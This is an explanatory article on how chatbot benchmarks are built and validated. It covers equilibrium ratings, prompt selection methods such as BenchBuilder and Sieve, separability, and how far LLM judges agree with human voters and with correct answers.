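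Rock-paper-scissors shows why copies don't change equilibrium ratings. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock, paper and scissors one third of the time, and all three have a rating of zero. If we add a second, identical rock, players choose the two rocks a combined one third of the time, and the ratings stay at zero. An ordinary average of results against all four options would rank paper first, because paper now beats two of them.

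The evaluation game is harder to solve because it has many equilibria. Liu and colleagues found 80 in which every player makes a fixed choice and calculated 128 with random choices, each of which gave different ratings. A common way to select one is to start with equal probabilities for all options and gradually move towards an equilibrium. But if the options are one prompt and three copies of another, equal probabilities give the copied prompt three quarters of the weight. Liu and colleagues instead use a measure called affinity entropy, which accounts for options with the same payoffs. It gives each of the two distinct prompts half the weight, however many copies there are.

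This approach builds on Nash averaging, a 2018 method that rates models in a two-player game against tasks. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes another method whose ratings don't change when someone adds copies.

### What equilibrium ratings cost

The guarantee covers only exact copies. Liu and colleagues also tested near copies by adding random noise of up to 0.01 to the payoffs, which range from −1 to 1. The rankings changed only gradually, even with 1,000 extra prompts. Payoffs could differ much more between real paraphrases, because the models may write different answers and the judge may reach different verdicts.

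Equilibrium ratings are also harder to interpret. A lead on the Elo scale translates into a predicted win rate, but an equilibrium rating has no such simple meaning. It depends mostly on a small set of prompts that separate the strongest models, so a common task on which they all do equally well may have almost no effect. Adding a model can change which prompts matter, and with them the other models' ratings. The ratings also depend on which equilibrium is chosen. Three models tied for first place in one version of the method but were separated in another.

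The method also requires comparing every model with every other model. With 17 models, 500 prompts and eight verdicts per pair of answers, Liu and colleagues collected 544,000 verdicts. Their program can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but they expect larger problems to be difficult.

For most benchmarks, removing duplicates and reporting results by category would be simpler, but the designers would still have to choose how much each category counts. In the spreadsheet example, model A wins 0% of the spreadsheet prompts and 75% of the others, so it leads only if spreadsheet prompts make up less than a third of the total weight.

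## Choosing prompts that tell models apart

After removing duplicates and weighting the categories, the designers still have to choose individual prompts. They can judge each prompt by its difficulty (how often models answer it badly), its discrimination (how strongly it separates better models from worse ones), and its realism (how closely it resembles what people ask chatbots). A prompt can have one of these properties without the others. A request for a polite email declining a meeting is realistic, but almost every current chatbot handles it well. A letter-counting puzzle may separate models sharply, although few people need a chatbot to count letters.

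A hard prompt is useless for ranking models if every model fails it. Pairwise comparison can hide this problem, because a judge comparing two wrong proofs may still prefer the one with the neater layout.

Prompts with low discrimination can hide a real difference between models as well as waste money. Suppose model A is better than model B on 70 of 100 prompts and worse on the other 30. A's win rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 79%. The designers add 400 prompts that both models answer equally well. If the judge calls all of these ties, A's win rate falls to 54% and the interval runs from 52% to 56%. A still clearly leads, but the extra verdicts have added nothing. If the judge picks a winner at random on each of the 400, A's expected win rate is still 54%, but the interval runs from 49.6% to 58.4%, so A's lead is no longer distinguishable from chance.

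### How BenchBuilder picks prompts

BenchBuilder is the program that selected Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. It relies on language models to rate each prompt before any chatbot has answered it. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* and the earlier post by LMSYS describe these steps:

1. The program starts with 200,000 prompts from Arena and removes duplicates, prompts in languages other than English, and conversations with more than one turn.
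2. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts on similar subjects get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups the prompts into about 4,000 topics.
3. A language model such as GPT-4 Turbo checks each prompt for seven qualities and gives it one point for each.
4. The program averages the points within each topic and drops the topics with low averages.
5. It randomly picks two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

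The seven qualities are whether the prompt asks for a specific output, needs specialist knowledge, has several parts or levels of reasoning, involves solving a problem, needs creativity, requires technical accuracy, and relates to a real-world use. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while "Design Styles and Influences" scored low. The cut-off for a topic's average score is 6 out of 7 in the post but 5 in the paper.

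Taking two prompts per topic prevents a popular subject from filling the benchmark with near-identical prompts. It also makes the benchmark less representative of real use, since a topic that thousands of visitors ask about counts as much as one that only a few dozen ask about.

LMSYS tested whether prompts with higher scores are better at telling models apart. The team sampled 50 prompts at each score and had GPT-4 Turbo compare GPT-4's answers with those of the weaker Llama 70B. GPT-4's win rate rose with the score. The same pattern held for Claude 3 Sonnet against the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and for Mistral Large against Mixtral. High-scoring prompts therefore bring out a known difference in ability, but one model in each pair was clearly stronger, so the test doesn't show that these prompts would separate two closely matched models.

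### Separability

Separability measures how well a whole benchmark tells models apart. It is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. On the first Arena-Hard leaderboard, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 46.8, with an interval from 44.7 to 49.0, and Claude 3 Haiku scored 41.5, with an interval from 38.7 to 44.0. The benchmark separates these two models, but not Haiku and Llama 3 70B, whose score of 41.1 falls within Haiku's interval.

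LMSYS compared several benchmarks on the same 20 models, which make 190 pairs.

| Benchmark | Prompts or judgments per model | Separability | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 160 | 22.6% | 43 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 800 | 83.2% | 158 |
| Arena (human votes) | more than 10,000 | 85.8% | 163 |
| Arena-Hard | 1,000 | 87.4% | 166 |

Arena-Hard separated almost four times as many pairs of models as MT-Bench, but the choice of prompts accounts for only part of this. MT-Bench also has far fewer prompts and scores each answer on its own. AlpacaEval compares answers with a baseline, as Arena-Hard does, and came within five percentage points of it without using BenchBuilder to select prompts.

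A fairer test changes only how the prompts are chosen. The researchers also ran BenchBuilder on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The selected prompts reached a separability of 86.7%, compared with 75.6% for randomly chosen ones. On Arena's prompts the gain was smaller, with 80.5% for the selected prompts and 74.7% and 76.3% for random ones. In both cases, selection helped much less than the comparison with MT-Bench suggests.

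Requiring non-overlapping intervals is stricter than an ordinary significance test. If two models' intervals are equally wide and their errors are independent, the gap between the models has to be about 1.4 times as large as the test requires. Separability therefore undercounts the pairs that a benchmark can tell apart.

Separability also depends on the judge. On Arena-Hard, it fell from 87.4% to 83.7% when Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo. LMSYS found that Claude rarely called an answer "significantly better" and sometimes overlooked small errors in code and maths that GPT-4 Turbo penalised.

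A benchmark can have high separability and still rank models in the wrong order. One that ranked models by average answer length, for example, would separate nearly all of them. So LMSYS also compared Arena-Hard's ranking with the human ranking, and it matched better than MT-Bench's did.

### WildBench and the second Arena-Hard

WildBench, which a team led by the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, also draws on conversations between real users and ChatGPT. Language models rated the difficulty of each candidate task, the team dropped tasks that every model rated easy, and people reviewed the rest. This left 1,024 tasks, including some with several turns, which BenchBuilder excludes.

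Each WildBench task has its own checklist of questions for the judge. In the pairwise part, the judge compares every model with three baselines of different strength. If two models both beat the weakest baseline on a prompt, that prompt can still separate them if only one beats the strongest. To limit length bias, WildBench counts a slight win as a tie when the winning answer is much longer.

Arena-Hard itself soon needed replacing. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a table of 72 models' results on the first version, Athene-V2-Chat (71.6%), Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B (71.5%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (71.4%) are in third to fifth place. The 0.2-point gap between third and fifth is much smaller than the original leaderboard's margins of error, which were around two points in each direction. GPT-4-0314 had also become too weak a baseline for comparing the best models.

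The developers released Arena-Hard v2.0 in April 2025. Its difficult prompts are mostly about software and maths, and they are all new, which addresses both saturation and leakage. It is also the first version to include creative writing, which fills a gap in what BenchBuilder selects. The judges are newer too, and the baseline for the difficult prompts is o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025.

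### Screening prompts by their answers

BenchBuilder and WildBench predict a prompt's usefulness from its text. Designers can also collect the models' answers first and keep the prompts on which the answers differ.

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, tested a way to choose prompts without needing verdicts. They measured how far two models diverged in the probabilities they assigned to the words of their own answers, then ranked the pairs of answers from most to least different. Human annotators recorded up to 54% fewer ties in the top fifth than in a random sample. The models were small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and many commercial models don't provide the necessary probabilities.

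Different answers can also be equally good. One prompt in that study asks for a sentence with the words "jump", "pool" and "swimsuit". One answer has a girl in a swimsuit jumping into a pool, and the other warns against jumping in without a swimsuit. Both are fine, so the comparison ends in a tie. The prompt with "kitchen", "sit" and "table" does separate the models, because one answer has a man sitting at a table in a kitchen and the other has the kitchen sitting at the table.

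Atul Anand's *Ask Which, Not How Good*, from September 2026, uses a judge's scores instead. Anand started with 71 candidate prompts of four kinds:

- 24 contain a false premise or make a request that sounds plausible but is unsafe.
- 18 combine several requirements that affect one another.
- 16 set a format or length that the judge can check.
- 13 depend on a checkable fact or calculation.

Five systems, each a model used with one particular prompt set-up, answered all 71 candidate prompts. GPT-4.1 scored each answer twice, from 0 to 5. Anand then kept the 38 prompts on which the variance between the systems' scores was at least 1.0, and named the resulting set Sieve. For example, scores of 5, 5, 4, 2 and 2 have a variance of 2.3, so the rule keeps that prompt. It removes a prompt with scores of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 4, which have a variance of 0.2, and also any prompt on which all five systems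 score zero. The main study used 30 of the 38 prompts.

The whole screening took about 720 calls to the judge, fewer than Arena-Hard needs to evaluate a single model. Scoring with a checklist separated the systems about four times worse than using one overall score.

### Did the screening find a real property?

Prompts chosen for large score differences will show large differences on the data used to choose them. Some of those differences are due to chance, such as one unusually bad answer or a judging error. Anand therefore kept GPT-4.1 out of the panel of nine judges that later scored Sieve and three other prompt sets.

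Anand measured discrimination as the share of the variation in scores that comes from which system wrote the answer. This share was 3.16 times as high on Sieve as on MT-Bench for judges from OpenAI, and 3.82 times as high for judges from Anthropic. The gain should have been larger for the OpenAI judges if the screening had merely captured the preferences of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

The split-half check tests whether prompts that separate some systems also separate others. Anand repeatedly divided the systems into two random halves, ranked the prompts by discrimination within each half, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.757 for Sieve, 0.597 for MT-Bench and 0.551 for Arena-Hard. The Sieve result is encouraging but imprecise (95% range 0.413 to 0.893), and it may be somewhat too high. Most models appeared in three set-ups, and Sieve's panel included repeat runs of some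 systems, so the two halves had models in common unless Anand kept each model's versions together.

A large variance doesn't guarantee that the better systems get the higher scores. Suppose A scores 5 and B scores 1 on one prompt, and the reverse on another. Each prompt seems useful on its own, but A and B have the same average across the two. Sieve has some of this problem. The variance between systems' overall scores was ten times as high as on MT-Bench (0.456 against 0.044), but the variance from systems doing well on different prompts also rose, from 0.286 to 0.474.

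Exam designers often check that people who do well on a question also do well on the rest of the exam. The same check would work for chatbots, but it would also remove prompts that test an unusual skill. A model that is excellent at one kind of task and mediocre at the rest would lose the prompts that show its strength.

### Which sets still separate the best models

Developers mostly want to compare models that are close in ability. Anand repeated the analysis with only ten frontier models, the strongest available at the time. The table shows the share of variation in scores that came from differences between models.

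| Prompt set | Prompts used | All systems | Frontier models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sieve | 30 | 16.6% | 1.9% |
| MT-Bench | 42 | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 32 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 17 | 19.2% | 15.7% |

Sieve lost nearly all its ability to tell models apart, while Arena-Hard kept most of it. Sieve's prompts only had to separate the five systems used for screening, and a prompt that a weak model fails may be easy for every strong one. To rank frontier models, designers should therefore screen prompts with frontier models.

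Arena-Hard's result is less certain than it appears in the table because it uses 17 of the benchmark's 500 prompts. The panels also differed slightly because Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 weren't available when Anand collected the Sieve answers. All the scores are pointwise, whereas Arena-Hard normally uses pairwise comparison. Still, the finding is consistent with how BenchBuilder chose the prompts, and the table contains no evidence that direct screening beats BenchBuilder's method.

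Sieve does have two other advantages. None of the variation between systems on Sieve came from different set-ups of the same model, compared with 56% on MT-Bench and 26% on Arena-Hard. A benchmark for ranking models should measure differences between models, not between set-ups. Sieve's scores were also almost unrelated to answer length, with a correlation of −0.004, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 on the public sets. Many of its prompts specify a length or format, so a model gains little by writing more.

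### What selection leaves out

BenchBuilder favours technical tasks. A prompt that scores 6 lacks only one of the seven qualities. A request for a poem about grief doesn't require technical accuracy or pose a problem to solve, so it scores at most 5. LMSYS describes the first Arena-Hard as mostly well-defined technical problems. The 250 creative writing prompts in version 2.0 reduce this imbalance, but they form a separate category that the designers added by hand.

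Harder prompts can change the order of the models as well as widen the gaps. In November 2025 Arena introduced Arena Expert, a ranking that uses only the 5.5% of prompts Arena considers most expert-level, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 1465 to 1460 on general prompts, which corresponds to a win rate of less than 51%. On expert prompts Claude led 1545 to 1440, which corresponds to a win rate of about 65%.

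Expert prompts also favoured models that reason before they answer. Their ratings were a median of 15 points higher than on general prompts, while those of other models were 9 points lower. The expert ranking is more useful for choosing a model for difficult work, and the general ranking for choosing one mostly for everyday questions. A benchmark that keeps only the prompts that best tell models apart may therefore rank them precisely, but on a different kind of work from the one its readers need help with.

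Anand calls Sieve a measurement instrument and doesn't claim that it represents real use. Anand chose the prompts because systems answer them differently. Sieve's ranking could be very reliable and still be little help in predicting which chatbot writes the better cover letter.

### The screening judge's blind spots

A screening judge can remove good prompts. If it can't find the errors in difficult proofs, it may give five very different proofs the same high score. The variance in scores is then close to zero, so the screen drops the prompt, even though a better judge would have found it highly informative. Using a better judge for the final evaluation doesn't help, because the prompt has already been removed.

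Anand's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic judges covers only prompts that passed the screening, so it cannot reveal this error. To look for it, one could have judges from two companies screen the same candidates, then examine the prompts that only one judge kept. Relevant experts could also check a sample of the rejected prompts.

The first Arena-Hard depended even more on a single company's models. OpenAI models rated the prompts, provided the baseline and judged the answers. LMSYS acknowledges that this could bias the selection, for example towards tasks that GPT models handle well. Nobody has directly measured such a bias, and the gain in separability doesn't rule it out, because prompts that favour one family can also separate models clearly.

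### Ageing and leakage

How well a prompt tells models apart depends on the models as much as on the prompt, so it changes as models improve. A coding task that separated good models from mediocre ones in 2024 may now be easy for all current models. The share of prompts labelled "hard" can also change. In May 2024 Arena created a Hard Prompts category for prompts with at least six of the seven qualities, and about 20% of prompts qualified. By November 2025 the category included about a third of all prompts. Visitors may have started to ask harder questions, or the labelling may have become less strict.

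Models can also get better at a benchmark because their developers trained them on its prompts or similar ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena, argues that companies with many models on the site may learn to suit its users' prompts, and reports a 112% gain from training on Arena data. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that this gain was on Arena-Hard, which uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so it isn't evidence about Arena itself. The objection is reasonable, but the result still matters for Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the same source as the training data. Such a gain doesn't require memorised prompts, and part of it may be real improvement on the kinds of tasks that Arena's visitors set.

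The most direct remedy is to replace the prompts regularly, and Arena receives plenty of new ones. Its *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* estimates that 70% to 80% of incoming prompts differ enough from all earlier ones to count as new. Many of the rest are greetings, test prompts, or repeats by the same visitor, which BenchBuilder would discard anyway.

Replacing the prompts makes old and new scores incomparable, so the designers have to run every model again. At LMSYS's 2024 estimate of $25 per model, rerunning the 72 models in the Stanford table would cost $1,800. Models that developers no longer offer drop out of the ranking permanently.

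Designers can also keep the prompts secret. The WildBench team kept its tasks out of the public WildChat data so that developers who train on WildChat wouldn't accidentally train on the test. However, secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find duplicate or faulty prompts. It is also never complete for commercial models, because testing one means sending the prompts to its developer's servers.

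## Agreement with human raters

Verdict agreement is how often an LLM judge and a person prefer the same answer from a pair. Rank agreement is how closely the judge's ordering of the models matches the ordering from human votes. A judge can do well on one and badly on the other. Rank agreement matters more for a leaderboard, but most of the early evidence for LLM judges concerned verdict agreement.

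### The MT-Bench human study

The claim that LLM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other comes from the 2023 MT-Bench study. Each of its 58 raters compared answers to at least 20 questions. Zheng and colleagues calculated how often GPT-4 and a randomly chosen rater agreed on the same pair of answers, and how often two randomly chosen raters did.

| Votes counted | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Two random judges |
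|---|---|---|---|
| All, first turn | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| All, second turn | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Without ties, first turn | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Without ties, second turn | 85% | 82% | 50% |

The well-known figure of over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and human raters excludes every comparison that either of them called a tie. GPT-4's conflicting verdicts count as ties, so they are excluded too. This removes about a third of the comparisons, probably including many of the hardest. With ties included, GPT-4 and a person agreed on only two thirds of all comparisons.

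GPT-4 can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge than they are. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A. Two random raters agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while a judge that picks A, the majority's choice, agrees with a random rater 80% of the time. No judge can do better here, since one rater in five prefers the other answer.

The test was also fairly easy, because the six models ranged from GPT-4, which scored 9.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, to LLaMA-13B, which scored 2.6. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the raters about 70% of the time on closely matched models, which are the ones developers mostly want to compare, and nearly 100% of the time on the most unevenly matched pairs.

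When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of the disagreements may therefore have come from raters' oversights, although a fluent explanation can also persuade people of a wrong verdict.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement of 66% means more when random verdicts would agree 33% of the time than when they would agree 50% of the time. The usual correction is:

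corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Using the chance levels in the table, GPT-4's first-turn agreement with people is 0.49 with ties and 0.70 without, compared with 0.45 and 0.62 between two people.

Cohen's kappa (κ) uses the same formula, but calculates the chance level from how often the judge and the human raters give each verdict. If people prefer the newer of two models on 90% of prompts, a judge that always picks the newer model agrees with them 90% of the time. Its κ is zero because chance agreement is also 90%.

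Correlation is a weaker test than κ for judges that give scores. A judge that always scores one point higher than people do has a perfect correlation with them but never gives the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those 36 also passed a test based on κ. The human annotators' average κ with each other was 0.80, so people can agree closely on some tasks.

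### Current judges and Arena votes

GPT-4 also agreed with Arena's voters in 2023. On about 3,000 votes, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the voter 87% of the time when ties were excluded, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for Claude. But GPT-3.5 and Claude declared far more ties, often because of position bias. With ties included, agreement was 64% for GPT-4, 54% for GPT-3.5 and 53% for Claude.

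Newer studies find much lower agreement. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare answers from 4,000 Arena votes cast between April and July 2025. The answers came from nine then-leading models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Before collecting the verdicts, the researchers predicted that κ would be low but that the rankings would still match the human one, with a median Kendall's τ above 0.8.

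| Judge | κ with voters | Kendall's τ with human ranking | Model pairs in the wrong order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The median κ was 0.22 and the median τ was 0.67, so only the first half of the prediction held. The κ values somewhat understate agreement because the sample excluded tie votes, but the judges could still declare ties, each of which counted as a disagreement. If human votes and judge verdicts both split evenly between left and right, the κ values correspond to agreement on about 54% to 70% of the pairs where the judges picked a winner. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

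Other recent results on Arena data are similar. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 and the voter picked the same winner 2,298 times and opposite winners 1,102 times, which is 68% agreement. GPT-4.1 declared a tie on only 4.25% of the prompts. Human voters pick a winner less often. In the data Han and Kim sampled from, about 27% of first votes on single-turn conversations were for a tie or "both bad".

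Combining many judges doesn't remove the disagreement with human raters. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found that the majority verdict of 17 judges contradicted the human vote on 34.3% of 17,325 Arena items. The study reused existing verdicts, so the judges may be older than the study.

Ba and colleagues also tried to predict, without human labels, which majority verdicts were wrong. Their risk score rises when the panel has no clear preference, when a judge's confidence doesn't fit the other judges' verdicts, and when swapping the answers changes the judges' probabilities. In the lower-risk half of the items, the majority contradicted the human voter on 19.5%. In one high-risk case, all 17 judges agreed with each other but not with the voter, and their probabilities depended heavily on the order of the answers, which raised the risk score.

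The drop in agreement from 87% in 2023 to between 54% and 70% is probably due in part to the models being compared. The 2023 votes included weak models such as Dolly-12B, whose answers were often clearly worse, while the nine models in Han and Kim's study were all strong. The drop therefore doesn't mean that judges have become worse.

### Agreement with correct answers

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) test LLM judges against correct answers instead of human preferences. They argue that crowd votes are a poor guide on hard problems, because a person who can't check a proof may choose the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. They think a judge should first check whether each answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass.

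They built the benchmark as follows:

1. They took difficult questions with known answers, covering knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.
2. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program marked the answers.
3. They kept the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once.
4. They removed answers that had failed only because of their format, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, for 350 pairs.

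The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so they have a similar style and self-preference can't favour either one. But the questions are difficult for GPT-4o, which puts it at a disadvantage as a judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same problem when the researchers built a second set of 270 pairs from its answers. It judged 64% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly, but only 45% of its own.

A judge gets credit only if it picks the correct answer in both orders, or picks it in one order and calls a tie in the other. With Arena-Hard's instruction, GPT-4o scored 56.6% and o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 80.9%. With a simpler instruction that asked only for a preference, GPT-4o scored 50.9%. A judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, so the researchers are too harsh when they describe GPT-4o's 50.9% as no better than random guessing.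 Guessing would score 50% only if the judge guessed once per pair and kept that guess in both orders.

Models usually judged pairs of answers about as accurately as they solved the problems themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. The gap was larger within individual subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly, while all four models in this comparison were better at judging maths than at solving it.

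Newer judges do much better. He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) combined the GPT-4o and Claude pairs into a set of 620 in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*. The open model Qwen3.5-35B was right on 87.4% of them when it scored answers from 1 to 10. Norman and colleagues report 96% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the original 350 pairs, though they used a different scoring method.

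Judges can therefore be very accurate on questions with a correct answer and still often disagree with Arena's voters. In Han and Kim's study, the larger Claude judges, Opus and Sonnet, agreed with voters less than the smaller Haiku did. The larger judges may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but the study didn't test this. Many Arena prompts also have no single correct answer, so judges and voters can disagree because of taste alone.

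### Random and one-sided errors

A judge that is often wrong can still rank models correctly if its errors are random. Suppose model A's answer is better on a share w of prompts, and the judge picks the wrong answer at random on a share e. A wins when it is better and the judge is right, or when it is worse and the judge is wrong:

observed win rate = w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(w − ½)

If the judge picks the wrong chatbot at random on a fraction e of prompts, the gap between chatbot A's win rate and 50% shrinks to 1 − 2e times its true size. For example, if A is better on 60% of prompts and the judge is wrong on 30%, A's win rate falls to 54%. A still leads, although the judge agrees with human raters on only 70% of prompts. A also keeps its lead at any other error rate below 50%, provided there are enough prompts to detect the smaller lead.

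A smaller error that always favours the same model can reverse the ranking. Suppose human raters prefer A on 54% of prompts, and the judge agrees with the raters on 90% of prompts. On the other 10%, the raters prefer A but the judge picks B because its answer is better formatted. A's win rate then drops to 44%, and B ranks first.

Random errors can also change a ranking if they are more common for some models than for others. In a baseline design, suppose A truly beats the reference model on 70% of prompts and B beats it on 65%. Because A's long proofs are hard to follow, the judge is wrong on 30% of A's comparisons but only 10% of B's. A's observed win rate is then 58% and B's is 62%.

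With pointwise scores, even a judge that treats all models alike can get the order wrong. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) finds that this consistency is enough to identify the ranking with two score levels, but not with three or more. Suppose half of model A's answers deserve 3 points and half deserve 1, while 90% of model B's deserve 2 and the rest deserve 1. A's true average is 2.0 and B's is 1.9. If the judge can't tell 2-point answers from 3-point ones and gives both 3 points, A's average stays at 2.0 but B's rises to 2.8.

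Han and Kim found clear signs of one-sided errors. Compared with human voters, GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's models by 24.5 percentage points and put 15 of the 36 model pairs in the wrong order. The Opus and Sonnet judges ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while human voters ranked it seventh.

A judge can favor some companies' models without damaging the ranking. Haiku rated Anthropic's models 10 points lower than voters did, and OpenAI's and Google's 10 to 13 points higher. But voters had also put Anthropic's three models in the last three places and OpenAI's and Google's in the first four. Haiku's preferences therefore mostly widened the gaps in the voters' ranking, which may be why it reproduced their order so well. If Anthropic's models were the best in the set, the same preferences could make the ranking less accurate.

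The number of verdicts each judge needed also fits this explanation. In 23 of the model pairs, the human win rate was at least 10 points from 50%. With samples of 25 verdicts, Haiku and Flash-Lite nearly always picked the same winner as the human votes in 22 of these pairs. The human votes needed samples of 50 or more for eight pairs. Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to settle on the human winner in 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, even with samples of up to 100 verdicts.

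### Measuring rank agreement

Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ both compare two rankings, and both equal 1 when the order is identical and −1 when it is reversed. Kendall's τ depends only on which pairs of models are in the same order, while Spearman's ρ uses the distance d between each model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and the formula assumes no tied ranks. Squaring the distances makes one large error count for more than several small ones. With 20 models, moving the first model to tenth place puts nine pairs in the wrong order, and so does swapping nine separate pairs of neighbours. Kendall's τ is 0.91 in both cases, but Spearman's ρ is 0.93 for the single move and 0.99 for the nine swaps.

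A benchmark can reach a high Spearman correlation even if it can't distinguish between models of similar rank. Suppose it sorts 20 models correctly into four groups of five, from best to worst, but orders the models within each group at random. Its average ρ would be 0.94 and its average τ 0.79, but developers couldn't use it to find the best of the top five models.

Confidence agreement takes uncertainty into account. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* defines it by giving each pair of models a score:

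- The score is 1 if the benchmark and Arena both separate the models with non-overlapping confidence intervals and put them in the same order.
- The score is −1 if both separate the models but in opposite orders.
- The score is 0 if either one fails to separate them.

The final figure is the average score. These are the results for 20 models, with Arena's English ranking of April 2024 as the human standard:

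| Benchmark | Spearman | Kendall | Confidence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 89.9% | 64.2% | 26.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 91.9% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 93.2% | 80.0% | 90.9% |

MT-Bench has only a slightly lower Spearman correlation than the other two, but its confidence agreement is far lower. It ranks the models in roughly the right order, but most of the differences between its scores are too small to distinguish from noise. Spearman correlation counts two models as correctly ordered even if their scores are almost equal and a different set of 80 questions might have reversed them.

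Confidence agreement is defined as an average over all 190 pairs, but the reported figures can't have been calculated that way. MT-Bench separates only 22.6% of the pairs, so its agreement could be at most 22.6%. The average must therefore leave out some pairs, but the difference between the benchmarks is too large for that omission to explain.

MT-Bench's predicted probabilities at least reflect the uncertainty in its rankings. The paper also reports a Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most. MT-Bench scored 0.09 when predicting which of two models ranks higher, better than AlpacaEval's 0.11 but worse than Arena-Hard's 0.069.

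Rank agreement also depends on which judge and which human ranking are used. On Arena-Hard, replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge lowered the Spearman correlation from 93.2% to 77.0%. Arena-Hard's widely quoted correlation of 98.6% comes from comparing its ranking with Arena's ranking for hard English prompts, with style control applied to both. That comparison suits a benchmark made of hard prompts, but it doesn't show that Arena-Hard predicts the general ranking equally well.

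### Do better judges give better rankings?

Designers often choose a judge by its verdict agreement, because a few hundred labelled pairs are enough to measure it. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, tested whether this works. They had twelve LLM judges each rank 18 chatbots and compared the rankings with Arena's. They then ordered the judges by this rank agreement, and again by verdict agreement on several collections of human labels.

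The two orders often differed. The clearest evidence comes from AlpacaFarm, a collection of human preferences that also records which model wrote each answer. The researchers used the same human labels to score judges on how often their verdicts matched the labels and on how closely their rankings of models matched the human ranking, and the two methods ordered the judges quite differently. Of the two, the order based on rankings was much closer to the one based on Arena, even though the chatbots and prompts were different.

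Verdict agreement is still useful for ruling out very poor judges. Most of the small open models in the study ranked chatbots badly, and when Llama 2 7B judged responses to AlpacaEval's prompts, its ranking correlated slightly negatively with Arena's. But among reasonably good judges, a difference of a few points in verdict agreement is a weak reason to prefer one for a leaderboard.

Agreement also depends on the verdict format. When GPT-4o compared every pair of chatbots on AlpacaEval's prompts, its ranking had a Spearman correlation with Arena's of 0.88 when it only named the better answer and 0.66 when it used a five-step scale. On Arena-Hard's prompts, the correlations were closer, at 0.94 and 0.92.

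Rank agreement also falls sharply for closely matched models. Gao and colleagues recalculated Kendall's τ using only pairs of models with similar Arena ratings, excluding pairs whose confidence intervals overlapped. For GPT-4o on AlpacaEval's prompts, τ was about 25 points lower when they kept only pairs up to roughly 40 rating points apart. A 40-point lead corresponds to a 56% win rate and is a large gap at the top of today's leaderboard. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) raises the same concern about judges of search results, and describes it as an open question whether they can detect small but meaningful differences between strong systems.

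A designer should therefore test a judge on models about as close in strength as those the benchmark will rank. Telling GPT-4 from LLaMA-13B is little evidence that a judge can order this year's top five models.

### How good is the human standard?

All these comparisons treat human votes as the standard, but a single vote is a noisy measure of an answer's quality. In the MT-Bench study, two people who both chose a winner disagreed almost one time in five. On Arena, only one person usually votes on each pair of answers, so we can't tell whether others would have agreed.

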